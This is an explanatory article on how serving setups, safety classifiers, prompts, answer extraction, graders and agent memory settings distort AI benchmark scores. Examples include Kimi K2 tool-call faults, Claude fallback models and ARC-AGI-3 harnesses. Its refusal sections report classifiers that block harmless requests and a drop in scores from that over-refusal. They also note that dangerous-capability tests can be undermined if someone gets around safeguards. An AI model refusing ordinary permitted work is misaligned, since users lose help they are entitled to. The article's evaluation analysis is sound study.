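vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how this happened to Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. The test consists of 4,000 requests, some of which should lead the model to call a tool. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls. On vLLM, it made 218.

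Three faults contributed. First, vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to it. Second, when an earlier message was empty, the template inserted a fragment of program code into the prompt. Third, vLLM discarded tool calls whose labels didn't have an exact form. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting the labels in earlier messages before the model sees them.

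After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. A benchmark run before the fix would have made Kimi K2 look very bad at using tools, even though its weights didn't change.

There were still 318 invalid calls. Some were for tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with software that restricts the model's calls to the available tools. This software partly explains the official service's perfect record, so the same weights should score lower without it.

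### Model developers test their providers

Moonshot turned this kind of check into a public test of the companies that run its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider the same 4,000 requests and measures two things. One is the share of tool calls that have a valid form. The other is how far the provider's copy agrees with Moonshot's about when to call a tool:

agreement = 2B / (P + M),

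where P and M are the numbers of requests on which the provider's copy and Moonshot's call a tool, and B is the number on which both do. Because the model samples its text at random, even Moonshot's own service agrees with itself only about 84% of the time on this measure for Kimi K2 0905. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 80%. The table shows some of the results from November 2025.

| Provider | Agreement | Tool calls | Valid calls |
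|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Together's copy of the model called tools at about the right times, but the calls were often invalid. Groq's copy made only valid calls, but too often it called a tool when Moonshot's did not, or the reverse. Either problem would lower the score on an agent benchmark, and the score alone would not show which one was the cause.

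In 2026 Moonshot AI replaced this with a broader set of checks, described in its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It had found that many of the strange benchmark scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings, so its service now requires a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons. The new test first checks that a provider enforces such settings, then runs two image tests, a mathematics test, the tool-call test and a coding test. The mathematics test is included because its long outputs reveal damage from compression and faults in the memory of earlier tokens, which short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

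MiniMax, another Chinese developer, publishes a similar test for its own models. EvalScope's adapted version, *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier*, always checks for replies that contain reasoning but no answer, which it describes as the most common fault.

Moonshot has a reason to present rivals unfavourably, because it sells access to its models and so competes with the companies it tests. It also treats its own service's output as correct. But it has published the code and half of the tool-call requests, so a provider can check its own result. Artificial Analysis avoids the conflict of interest by running the reference copy itself. It also found large differences in tool use, with some providers of gpt-oss-120B scoring 22% on its tool-calling test, against 37% for the reference.

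### Refusals and fallback models

Safeguards can also stop closed models from answering. Anthropic uses safety classifiers, separate programs that check for requests about dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they sometimes block harmless requests too. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's apps send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 by default. Developers who use the model through the API, the interface for other software, get a refusal unless they turn on this fallback.

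Anthropic says in a footnote to *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that Opus 4.8 took over after refusals by Opus 5 and Fable 5 on Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks. A score with this kind of fallback measures a system of two models and a classifier rather than a single model. The difference matters more when the second model takes over more often.

According to the system card, the classifiers refused requests in 4% of Opus 5's trials. Opus 5 scored 44.4%, so counting those trials as failures would lower its score to 40.4% at worst, still above the 37.5% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which never triggered a refusal. For Fable 5, the classifiers refused requests in 26% of trials. It scored 33.7% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but could have scored anywhere from 7.7% to 33.7% without it. We can't tell from these figures what Fable 5 would have scored if it had been free to finish every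 task, so we can't tell whether it is better or worse than Sol at this kind of work.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, published results under both rules in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It ran the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then counted every task they had helped with as a failure. This lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 85.0% to 79.0%. On SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), the score fell from 22.9% to 10.7%, because a fallback model had helped with 195 of the 262 tasks.

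The SRE Bench percentages also imply a third score, 42% on the tasks Fable 5.1 handled alone. They correspond to 60 successes with fallback and 28 without, and those 28 came from the 67 tasks that the model handled alone. The tasks that involved a fallback model had a success rate of only 16%. The 42% isn't a fair estimate for the whole test, since the blocked tasks may have been harder. But the 10.7% score counts as failures the three quarters of tasks that the model never got to finish, so someone who saw only that score might think the model was poor at this work.

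The effect was even larger for the earlier Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the model scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond with fallback and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures, a drop from second place to 94th on Vals AI's ranking.

It can be hard to tell which model completed a task. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs. The switch can happen mid-task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on most of its biology benchmarks, more than half of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. If a second model takes over at that point, both may affect the result.

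Developers can also change the safeguards without changing the model's name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, then re-released it with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on the coding test APEX-SWE, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which blocked more harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Scores on office tasks hardly changed, which fits that explanation.

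### When to count a failed run as wrong

Evaluators should count failures as wrong answers when the score is meant to show what a user will get. Someone choosing a provider needs to know if one request in ten fails, and someone who wants help with biology needs to know if a model will refuse most of their questions. Answers that exceed a token or time limit should also count as wrong when the limit is part of the job, as when a coding assistant has to reply within a minute.

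Counting serving errors as failures is misleading when people take the score as a measure of the model's ability. Epoch AI counted them as failures in its provider experiment because it was testing the providers, but on its public benchmarking hub it resolves errors before reporting a score, except in extreme cases. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* reports the error rate separately, so readers can see both how often a provider fails and how the completed requests went.

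Leaving failed runs out of the average is usually no better. In the opening example, it would raise the model's score from 68% to 80% by removing mostly hard questions. It also means two models are no longer scored on the same questions, because different ones are removed for each.

Retrying is fair after some failures but not others. If a busy provider rejects a request, the model hasn't started to answer, so a second try gives it no advantage. But a model's replies to the same question vary in length, so if the evaluator retries after each timeout until a reply finishes in time, the score will come from the shorter replies. Retrying at lower effort, as Anthropic did in the mathematics contest, also changes the setting. This hardly matters for one solution in 24, but if half were retried this way, the score would no longer describe max effort.

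Refusals cause the most serious mistakes in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. A model that refuses every question about a weapon scores zero whether or not it knows the answers, and it may score higher if someone finds a way around the safeguards. Anthropic therefore also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. The released version of Opus 5 refused to run political influence campaigns, so that test couldn't measure whether it was able to. The helpful-only version did attempt them, and Anthropic found that it was far from able to run one on its own.

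## How much do prompt wording, output format and answer extraction matter?

A model that finishes every question can still lose marks because of how the harness asks for the answer or reads it. Rewording an ordinary benchmark prompt seems to change current reasoning models' scores by only a few points. But a model's score can change by tens of points if the harness makes the model answer before it can reason, or misreads what it wrote.

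### Prompt wording

Older models could be extremely sensitive to the layout of a prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting, not the meaning, of prompts with worked examples. The largest gap in accuracy between formats was 76 points, with the open model LLaMA-2-13B. Typical gaps were smaller, but the sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more worked examples, and after training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a test with one fixed format could favour some models by accident. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible formats.

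In the same year, a dispute broke out over MMLU scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, and its score for Meta's LLaMA did not match the one in Meta's paper. Analytics India Magazine attributed the mismatch to different code for running the test. It also reported that a researcher, Yao Fu, had rerun the test with simple prompts and found that LLaMA scored higher than a rival model, Falcon. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running the same MMLU questions by using each on the same models. The programs came from the research group EleutherAI, Stanford University and MMLU's creators.

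*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from Stanford's research centre on large AI models (CRFM), gives a later example of such a mismatch. It cites a score of 71.8% from Google's Gemini paper and one of 65.22% from outside researchers for the same model, both with five worked examples in the prompt. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, and chance can't explain the 6.6-point gap. Stanford CRFM points out that many developers don't describe their prompts in enough detail for anyone else to recreate them.

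The table shows how the GPQA Diamond prompts of four testing libraries differ, based on the templates that Epoch AI collected.

| Library | Asks for step-by-step thinking | Form of answer it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | One of the letters A to D |
| Groq's openbench | No | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter |

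Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss at high effort, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread is not statistically significant on a test of 198 questions, and Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it kept the settings the same. A swing like LLaMA-2-13B's is therefore very unlikely for this model, but a test of this size could easily miss a real effect of 2 or 3 points. The experiment also covered only one model family and one multiple-choice benchmark. Epoch AI thinks prompts matter little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks but can matter a lot for agents.

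### Does reasoning make a model less sensitive to wording?

A reasoning model can restate a question before answering it, which might make the original wording matter less. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied both the wording and the reasoning effort. Each problem describes a line of people in shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks whether one person is in front of another. An equivalent version reverses some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles them all. Half the correct answers are yes, so guessing would score 50%.

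The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original and reworded versions.

| Effort | Up to 1,024 names: original → reworded | 2,048 names: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% → 82.6% | 67.0% → 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% → 96.9% | 64.5% → 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% → 98.8% | 85.0% → 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% → 99.4% | 94.0% → 65.0% |

With up to 1,024 names, reasoning made GPT-5.4 less sensitive to wording. It gave the same answer to both versions 79% of the time with reasoning off and 99% at high effort. But with 2,048 names, at high effort it scored 94% on the original wording and only 65% on the equivalent wording. No answer hit the token limit, and with 200 pairs of problems the gap is far too large to be chance.

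The length of the list may not be the cause, because Jiang and Zhai also changed where they reworded statements. In lists of up to 1,024 names, they reworded a block of statements at one end of the line. In lists of 2,048 names, each statement had a 50% chance of being reworded, which scattered the changes along the whole line. Scattered changes seem to be harder, since using them in the shorter lists, with reasoning off, lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the reworded version from 82.6% to 74.9%. Jiang and Zhai don't report the same comparison with reasoning on, so the near-perfect scores on shorter lists may overstate how well reasoning works on reworded statements.

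Rewording can also make a model reason for longer. At high effort on the shorter lists, GPT-5.4 used an average of 2,052 reasoning tokens on the original version and 3,455 on the reworded one. Longer reasoning can lower the score when the token limit is tight. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning on and a budget of 24,000 tokens, got 100.0% of its finished answers right on the original wording and 99.6% on the reworded one. When unfinished answers were counted as wrong, it scored 87.0% and 79.1%. Nearly all of that 8-point difference came from running out of tokens.

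With reasoning off, the wording could change which model scored higher. On problems that described lines of people in terms of front and behind, GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.4%. When Jiang and Zhai described the same lines in terms of left and right, GPT-4.1 fell to 70.9% and Qwen rose to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of the left-and-right questions, although the correct answer was no for half of them.

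GPT-5-mini, at minimal effort, scored 70.0% on the original front-and-behind problems and 72.0% on the reworded ones, but in about a third of the pairs it got exactly one version right. Some of those answers would probably have changed in a rerun with the same wording.

Results from smaller reasoning models are less reassuring, because changing the prompt raised some scores and lowered others. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested seven open models with three kinds of prompt: a plain question, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and the same request with worked examples. On 238 school maths problems from GSM8K, Gemma-4-26B scored 79.4% with the plain prompt and 68.1% with worked examples. On harder maths problems, the smaller Gemma-4-E4B's score rose from 63.0% with the plain prompt to 69.3% with worked examples.

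In a weighted average of four tests, Gemma-4-26B came first with the plain prompt, and Gemma-4-E4B came first with each of the other two prompts. The rest of the ranking hardly changed, and some of the gaps between the top two models were small enough to be due to chance. Manik and Wang limited replies to between 256 and 1,024 tokens, depending on the test, so the models had little room to reason. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much wording matters to a reasoning model that can use as many tokens as it needs.

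### Output formats that leave no room to reason

A language model writes its text in order, so reasoning can improve an answer only if it comes first. Some harnesses require structured output, a machine-readable form with named fields, and software can enforce the form by blocking any token that would break it. If the answer field comes first, the model has to guess where it would normally have started reasoning, and a later explanation field can't improve the answer. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of starting its reasoning with "First" and a 10% chance of starting with a bare letter (4% for C, 3% for B, 2% for A and 1% for D). The software blocks "First" and rescales the other probabilities, so the model answers C 40% of the time and B 30% of the time.

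A required output format is less of a problem for models that reason in a hidden chain of thought, because it restricts only the visible reply. For other models, evaluators can ask for the explanation before the answer. The standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reproduces, tells the model to give an explanation, then the answer, then a confidence level. For CritPt, a test of research-level physics, Artificial Analysis has the model solve the problem in any format in one request, then put its answer into the code that the grader needs in a second.

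Manik and Wang measured how much models' scores drop when they must answer immediately, using 500 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. One prompt allowed only the answer, while another allowed up to four short reasoning steps and asked for the answer's letter on a separate last line. They also applied two answer-extraction rules to the same replies, and averaged the scores over four models.

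| Prompt | Main extraction rule | Alternative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| Short reasoning, then the answer | 89.3% | 92.0% |

Short reasoning raised the score by 31 points under the main rule but by only 19 under the alternative one. So about 12 of the 31 points seem to come from answers being easier to find, and most of the rest probably comes from the reasoning. The split is rough because the alternative rule also makes errors. But reasoning also increased the share of replies in which the main rule could find no answer, from 3.3% to 7.4%.

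Asking a model to reason without letting it write out the reasoning can lower its score. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Gemma-4-26B scored 60.2% with a plain prompt but 41.8% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and still allowed only the answer in the reply. Adding worked examples to the second prompt raised the score to 69.8%, so the restriction alone doesn't explain the drop.

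Models may also do less hidden reasoning when asked for a one-letter reply. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) asked models to choose between two options in 18 dilemmas, such as fairness against loyalty, and reply with a single letter. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5 reasoned before only 22% of its replies to the English version, and at low and medium effort it never did. These questions have no right answer, and models may reason less about them than about a physics problem. Won and colleagues didn't compare one-letter replies with longer ones, so the format may not be the reason.

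The language of the prompt also made a large difference. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned before 21% of its replies in Korean and 78% of those in English. Claude Opus 5 seemed to show the opposite pattern, but its two tests also differed in how they requested reasoning.

### The order of the answer options

A test can produce a meaningless score if its answer options aren't shuffled. In the copy of TruthfulQA that Manik and Wang first used, option A was correct for all 500 questions. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, scored between 99.6% and 100% across three prompts. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and the extraction rule, it scored between 0.6% and 10.0%. Choosing A every time would have scored 23.8% on the shuffled version, so the model was not just choosing A. It may often have failed to give a readable answer.

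Shuffling the answer options stops a preference for one letter from earning extra marks, but the preference remains. If a model always answers B on a four-option test with a balanced answer key, it scores 25%, the same as the average score from random guessing. An evaluator can tell the two apart by asking each question with the options in different orders. A model that responds to the content will change its letter when its chosen option moves.

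Won and colleagues asked each of their 18 dilemmas 20 times in each order of the options, and counted how many got the same majority letter in both orders. A model with no preference between the options would give the same majority letter on about six of the dilemmas by chance.

| Model | Usual client | Direct access, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
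| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 of 18 | – | 4 of 18 |

With reasoning on, all three models' counts fell below the level expected from chance. But reasoning can't explain the whole improvement. Claude Opus 4.8's count fell from 11 to 7 when Won and colleagues replaced Anthropic's command-line client with direct access to the model, and reasoning was off both times. Sonnet's count of 9 was also close enough to 6 that the difference could be due to chance.

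Won and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels, from low to max. At every level, it kept the same letter on at most one of the 18 dilemmas when the order of the choices changed. The model had almost no order bias to begin with, so this result can't show whether higher effort would help a model with a strong bias. Order probably matters less on a benchmark question when the model knows the answer than on a dilemma where either choice is defensible.

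### Answer extraction

Artificial Analysis publishes its extraction rules for multiple-choice questions, which makes it possible to follow one reply through them. The prompt asks the model to end with a line such as "Answer: A". Suppose the question is the one about American incomes in 1850, where B is correct, and the model ends its reply with:

"The best estimate is roughly $3,000. The answer is B."

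If a model correctly replies "The answer is B", a harness that accepts only the word "Answer" followed by a colon and a letter would mark the question wrong, because the reply has no colon. Artificial Analysis tries this strict pattern first, then eight others if it fails. One of them matches "answer is" followed by a letter, so the harness extracts the B and marks the question right. If a pattern matches more than once, the harness takes the last match, because a model may correct itself.

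Tolerant rules make different mistakes. If the model writes "The answer is about $3,000, so option B", the same pattern extracts the "a" of "about", and the correct answer is still marked wrong. A later pattern accepts any capital letter followed by a full stop. It would extract the B from "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B.", a refusal that Won and colleagues received from Claude Haiku 4.5 on one of their dilemmas. If a model gave the same refusal to the 1850 question, it would be marked correct.

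Won and colleagues first used an extraction rule that accepted an A or B from anywhere in a reply, including error messages from the provider. On one dilemma, 26 of Haiku's 40 replies were refusals or hedged answers, which the rule counted as choices. This made Haiku seem to favour one letter when it had mostly declined to choose. A stricter rule, which required the reply to begin with A or B, removed 40 of Haiku's 719 replies and only one reply in total from the other seven models whose replies they could recheck.

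Text after a correct answer can also affect the score. In the discussion under Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user pointed out a fault in the scoring of DROP, the reading test. Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" to one question, then written a new passage about a basketball team. The harness compared the whole output with the answer key, not just the "10". Hugging Face replied that it had found other problems in the DROP scores.

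The choice of rule made an enormous difference to Phi-4-Reasoning in Manik and Wang's tests. They scored its replies with a strict rule, then searched the full text for a likely answer. These are the results with the plain prompt:

| Test | Strict rule | Tolerant search | Replies with no answer found by the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 30.3% | 84.9% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 4.2% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

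On ARC-Challenge, the strict rule extracted a letter from every reply, but often not the one the model gave as its final answer. An evaluator who checked only for missing answers would not have noticed these errors.

The GSM8K result looks more like truncation, though Manik and Wang describe it mainly as a failure to produce answers in the form the harness needs. The model's replies averaged about 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens at four characters per token, and the limit was 512 tokens. Most replies probably ended in the middle of the reasoning, before giving a final answer. The tolerant score of 45.4% may therefore count intermediate numbers that the model would later have rejected, and miss problems it would have solved with more tokens. Neither score is a good estimate of the model's ability at school maths.

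Extraction can also change how methods compare. When Potamitis and colleagues improved the prompts and extraction rules in ReasonBENCH, the simple strategies gained most. Plain prompting's score nearly tripled, while the best strategy, which searches with a group of agents, rose only from 0.458 to 0.546, so its lead over plain prompting shrank by about a third. Voting among several chains of thought had been clearly behind ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions (0.228 against 0.295). After the changes, the two were about level, at 0.410 and 0.391. Potamitis and colleagues changed the prompts and extraction rules together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

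### Equivalence checkers and model graders

After extracting a model's answer, a grader must recognize whether it is correct even when it is written differently from the reference answer. If the reference answer is 1.5, a program that compares characters would reject 3/2, although the two are equal. For AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test it has since retired, Artificial Analysis first used SymPy, a program that does algebra, to put answers into a standard form. If that failed, a language model judged whether the model's answer and the reference answer were equal.

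The instructions for that model came from OpenAI's simple-evals, and they deliberately make it reject some correct answers. They allow only trivial simplifications, and give 3245/5 and 649 as an example of a pair to mark as different, although the two are equal. This stops the grader from doing work that the tested model should have done. The instructions also tell it to be generous about units, so "64 square feet" matches "64". Two graders with different instructions on these points would score the same answers differently.

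Open-ended questions usually need a language model as the grader. For Humanity's Last Exam, the grader gets the question, the reply and the official answer, with instructions to judge only whether the answers match, not to solve the problem. It may accept a number "within a small margin of error", but the instructions don't specify the margin. An agent that reported 96.12 instead of 96.124991, as in the CORE-Bench case, might pass with one grader and fail with another. Artificial Analysis chose its current grader, GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort, after comparing graders with human judgments. Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can noticeably change a score.

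A grader can make two kinds of mistake. If it rejects a share *r* of the correct answers and accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, a model whose true accuracy is *p* gets a measured score of

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

If scoring rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 86%, and a true accuracy of 10% is measured as 14%. Wrongly rejected answers matter most when strong models take easy tests, and wrongly accepted answers matter most on hard tests where nearly every answer is wrong.

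If a grader's error rates are the same for every model, it shrinks the gaps between models but doesn't change their order. If it rejects a fraction r of correct answers and accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, the measured gap is 1 − r − f times the true gap. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 9 if r + f = 0.1. The order can change if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's style of answer. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects 2% of the correct answers from the model that writes short replies and 10% from the one that writes long replies, they score 78.4% and 72%.

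Correcting the answer key can change scores as much as changing the grader. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-LCR, its 100-question test of reasoning over long documents, it corrected 16 answers, which alone could move a model's score by up to 16 points. It also clarified the grading instructions and changed the grader, and it warns against directly comparing scores from the old and new versions.

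## What happens when the harness changes what an agent remembers and can do?

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so at each turn the harness sends it a record of the earlier turns. The model can't use anything the record leaves out. In the best-documented example of this effect, changing two memory settings tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. At each turn, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and replies with one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It has to find out by experiment what each action does and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

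The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, then

level score = min(1.15, h / a)².

The baseline is the number of actions taken by the median human tester who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would score 1%, but the harness stops agents at five times the baseline. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and in a six-level game the first level is worth less than 5% of the total.

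Forgetting therefore lowers an agent's score. An agent that forgets what a key does has to press it again to find out. If this doubles the number of actions it needs to complete a level, it loses three quarters of the marks for that level, and it is less likely to reach the later levels, which carry most of the marks.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's official test in July 2026, up from 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. ARC Prize had already studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI then read some of Sol's attempts in the same way, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to two features of the official harness.

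The first was that the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action. Suppose a model tries pressing "up" on its first turn and a blue block moves. On the second turn it reasons that the block is its player, that a red cell probably opens the barrier, and that reaching the cell takes five moves. It replies with one move and a short note, "heading for the red cell". On the third turn, the official harness sends back the grids, the moves and the note, but not the reasoning. The model has to work out again why it was heading for the red cell and what it planned to do next.

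With retained reasoning, the second turn's chain of thought stays in the conversation on the third turn, so the model can continue with its plan. The evaluator doesn't need to see the reasoning. In OpenAI's newer interface for developers, the Responses API, the harness passes the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers supply the hidden text.

The second feature was rolling truncation. When the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell. A late level can take a person 50 actions. By the end of such a level, the harness had deleted the turn on which the model in the example learned what "up" does.

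Compaction replaces old messages with a summary, such as "up moves the block, the red cell opens the barrier, level 1 solved". The summary may leave out a detail that matters later, but it can keep an important discovery no matter how old it is. Rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages regardless of what they contain. According to OpenAI, a model under rolling truncation also spends much of its time with a nearly full context, which can slightly impair its performance.

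OpenAI ran Sol at max effort on the 25 public games. Its score rose from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Each game is worth 4 percentage points, so the gain equals full marks on about six more games and is probably too large to be luck. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

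The fall in tokens makes sense if the model no longer has to work out the game from scratch at every turn. Suppose working out the game takes 3,000 tokens and continuing an existing plan takes 450. Over 100 actions, a model that starts again each time writes 300,000 tokens, while a model that works out the game only once writes about 48,000.

OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so we can't tell how much came from each setting. It says that retained reasoning shortened Sol's thinking before each action and made its strategies more coherent, and that compaction then improved results further.

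### Why 7.8% is the wrong starting point

Sol's 7.8% comes from the ARC Prize leaderboard, which uses 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize shows only to the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI used the public games instead, so the effect of the two settings is the rise from 13.3% to 38.3%, not from 7.8% to 38.3%.

The same problem affects the comparison in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which sets Sol's 38.3% against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. These scores don't show which model is better, because the games, harness and effort level also differed. Opus 5 played the semi-private games with the official harness, and ARC Prize tested it only at high effort because the testing window was short.

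Readers can't reliably convert a score on one set of games into a score on the other, because the ARC Prize Foundation has contradicted itself about which set is harder. In its April paper, the foundation described the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but in its testing policy it now says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's two scores with the official harness fit the paper's description, but Sol is only one model.

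### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The minimal Standard harness carries forward only any notes the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table lists ARC Prize's scores and costs at every effort level.

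| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising effort from medium to max added 24 points with the Standard harness and almost nothing with the Provider Adapter. Someone who tested with only one of these harnesses would not see that the effect of effort depends on the harness.

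Reasoning can partly make up for missing memory. With the Standard harness, Astra has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from old grids and its own notes. More reasoning effort gives it more room to do this and may also help it write better notes. Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, such as "rotate=(49,18)" to record where to click to rotate something. With the Provider Adapter, it can reuse its earlier conclusions, so a little reasoning at each turn may be enough.

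The scores with the Provider Adapter are also so close to 100% that more effort could barely raise them, which is called a ceiling effect. With the Standard harness, going from medium to max effort multiplied the odds (the share of marks won divided by the share lost) by 2.7. If effort had improved the odds by the same factor with the Provider Adapter, the score would have risen only from 98.4% to 99.4%. The table therefore can't show whether effort really matters less when a model keeps its reasoning, and finding out would take harder games.

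ARC Prize ran each setting once, and its policy is not to average over runs. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points. With the Provider Adapter, the gap between high effort (99.9%) and max (98.6%) is less than one game, so it is not evidence that high is better. With the Standard harness, the rise from 17.5% at low to 62.7% at max is far too large for a difference of one game to explain. Cost makes repeats difficult, since the 12 runs cost about $359,000 in total and each exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's own policy.

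The row for no reasoning looks odd because, with the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with reasoning off as at low effort. One likely explanation is that a model without hidden reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that working moves into the hidden chain of thought, which the harness throws away. Outside evaluators may not be able to check this, since OpenAI's public service rejects the "none" setting for Astra.

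### Why more effort cost less

With the Standard harness, max effort cost $26,098 and medium effort cost $48,090, even though a model normally writes more per turn at max effort. Max effort was probably cheaper because the model took fewer turns. Each action requires a new request that sends the history again, so a model that needs fewer actions can cost less even if it thinks longer about each one.

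The stopping rule increases the difference. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 50 actions. A model that matches the baseline makes 50 requests, while one that never solves the level makes 250 before the harness stops it. Even if each request costs twice as much at max effort, solving the level at max effort costs less than half as much as failing it at a lower effort.

An agent that gets stuck on an early level never plays the later ones, so a very weak agent can also be cheap to run. This may be why low effort cost less than medium with the Standard harness. The most expensive agent may be one that reaches the late levels and then wanders around in them.

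ARC Prize also compared the harnesses on the 167 public and semi-private cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both. The Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. The comparison leaves out every game that Astra could solve only with its memory intact, and those may be the games where memory saves the most tokens and time.

### The argument over which harness is fair

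ARC Prize chose a minimal harness, with the same prompt and no tools, so that it could compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also wanted to measure how well a model copes with something new, rather than how much work people had put into preparing it for the test. The human testers had no preparation, and the foundation holds that a future general AI should not need special help either.

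Its best evidence concerns harnesses that researchers built for particular games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without such a harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Scores like these are weak evidence of how the model would do in a game nobody had prepared it for.

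OpenAI argues that the official harness removed a feature its models rely on. The company trains them to keep their reasoning from turn to turn and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. In its view, a test without this feature is therefore a poor guide to the product people would use. OpenAI has an interest here, since it sells the interface it recommends and ran the test on its own model. But ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its main point.

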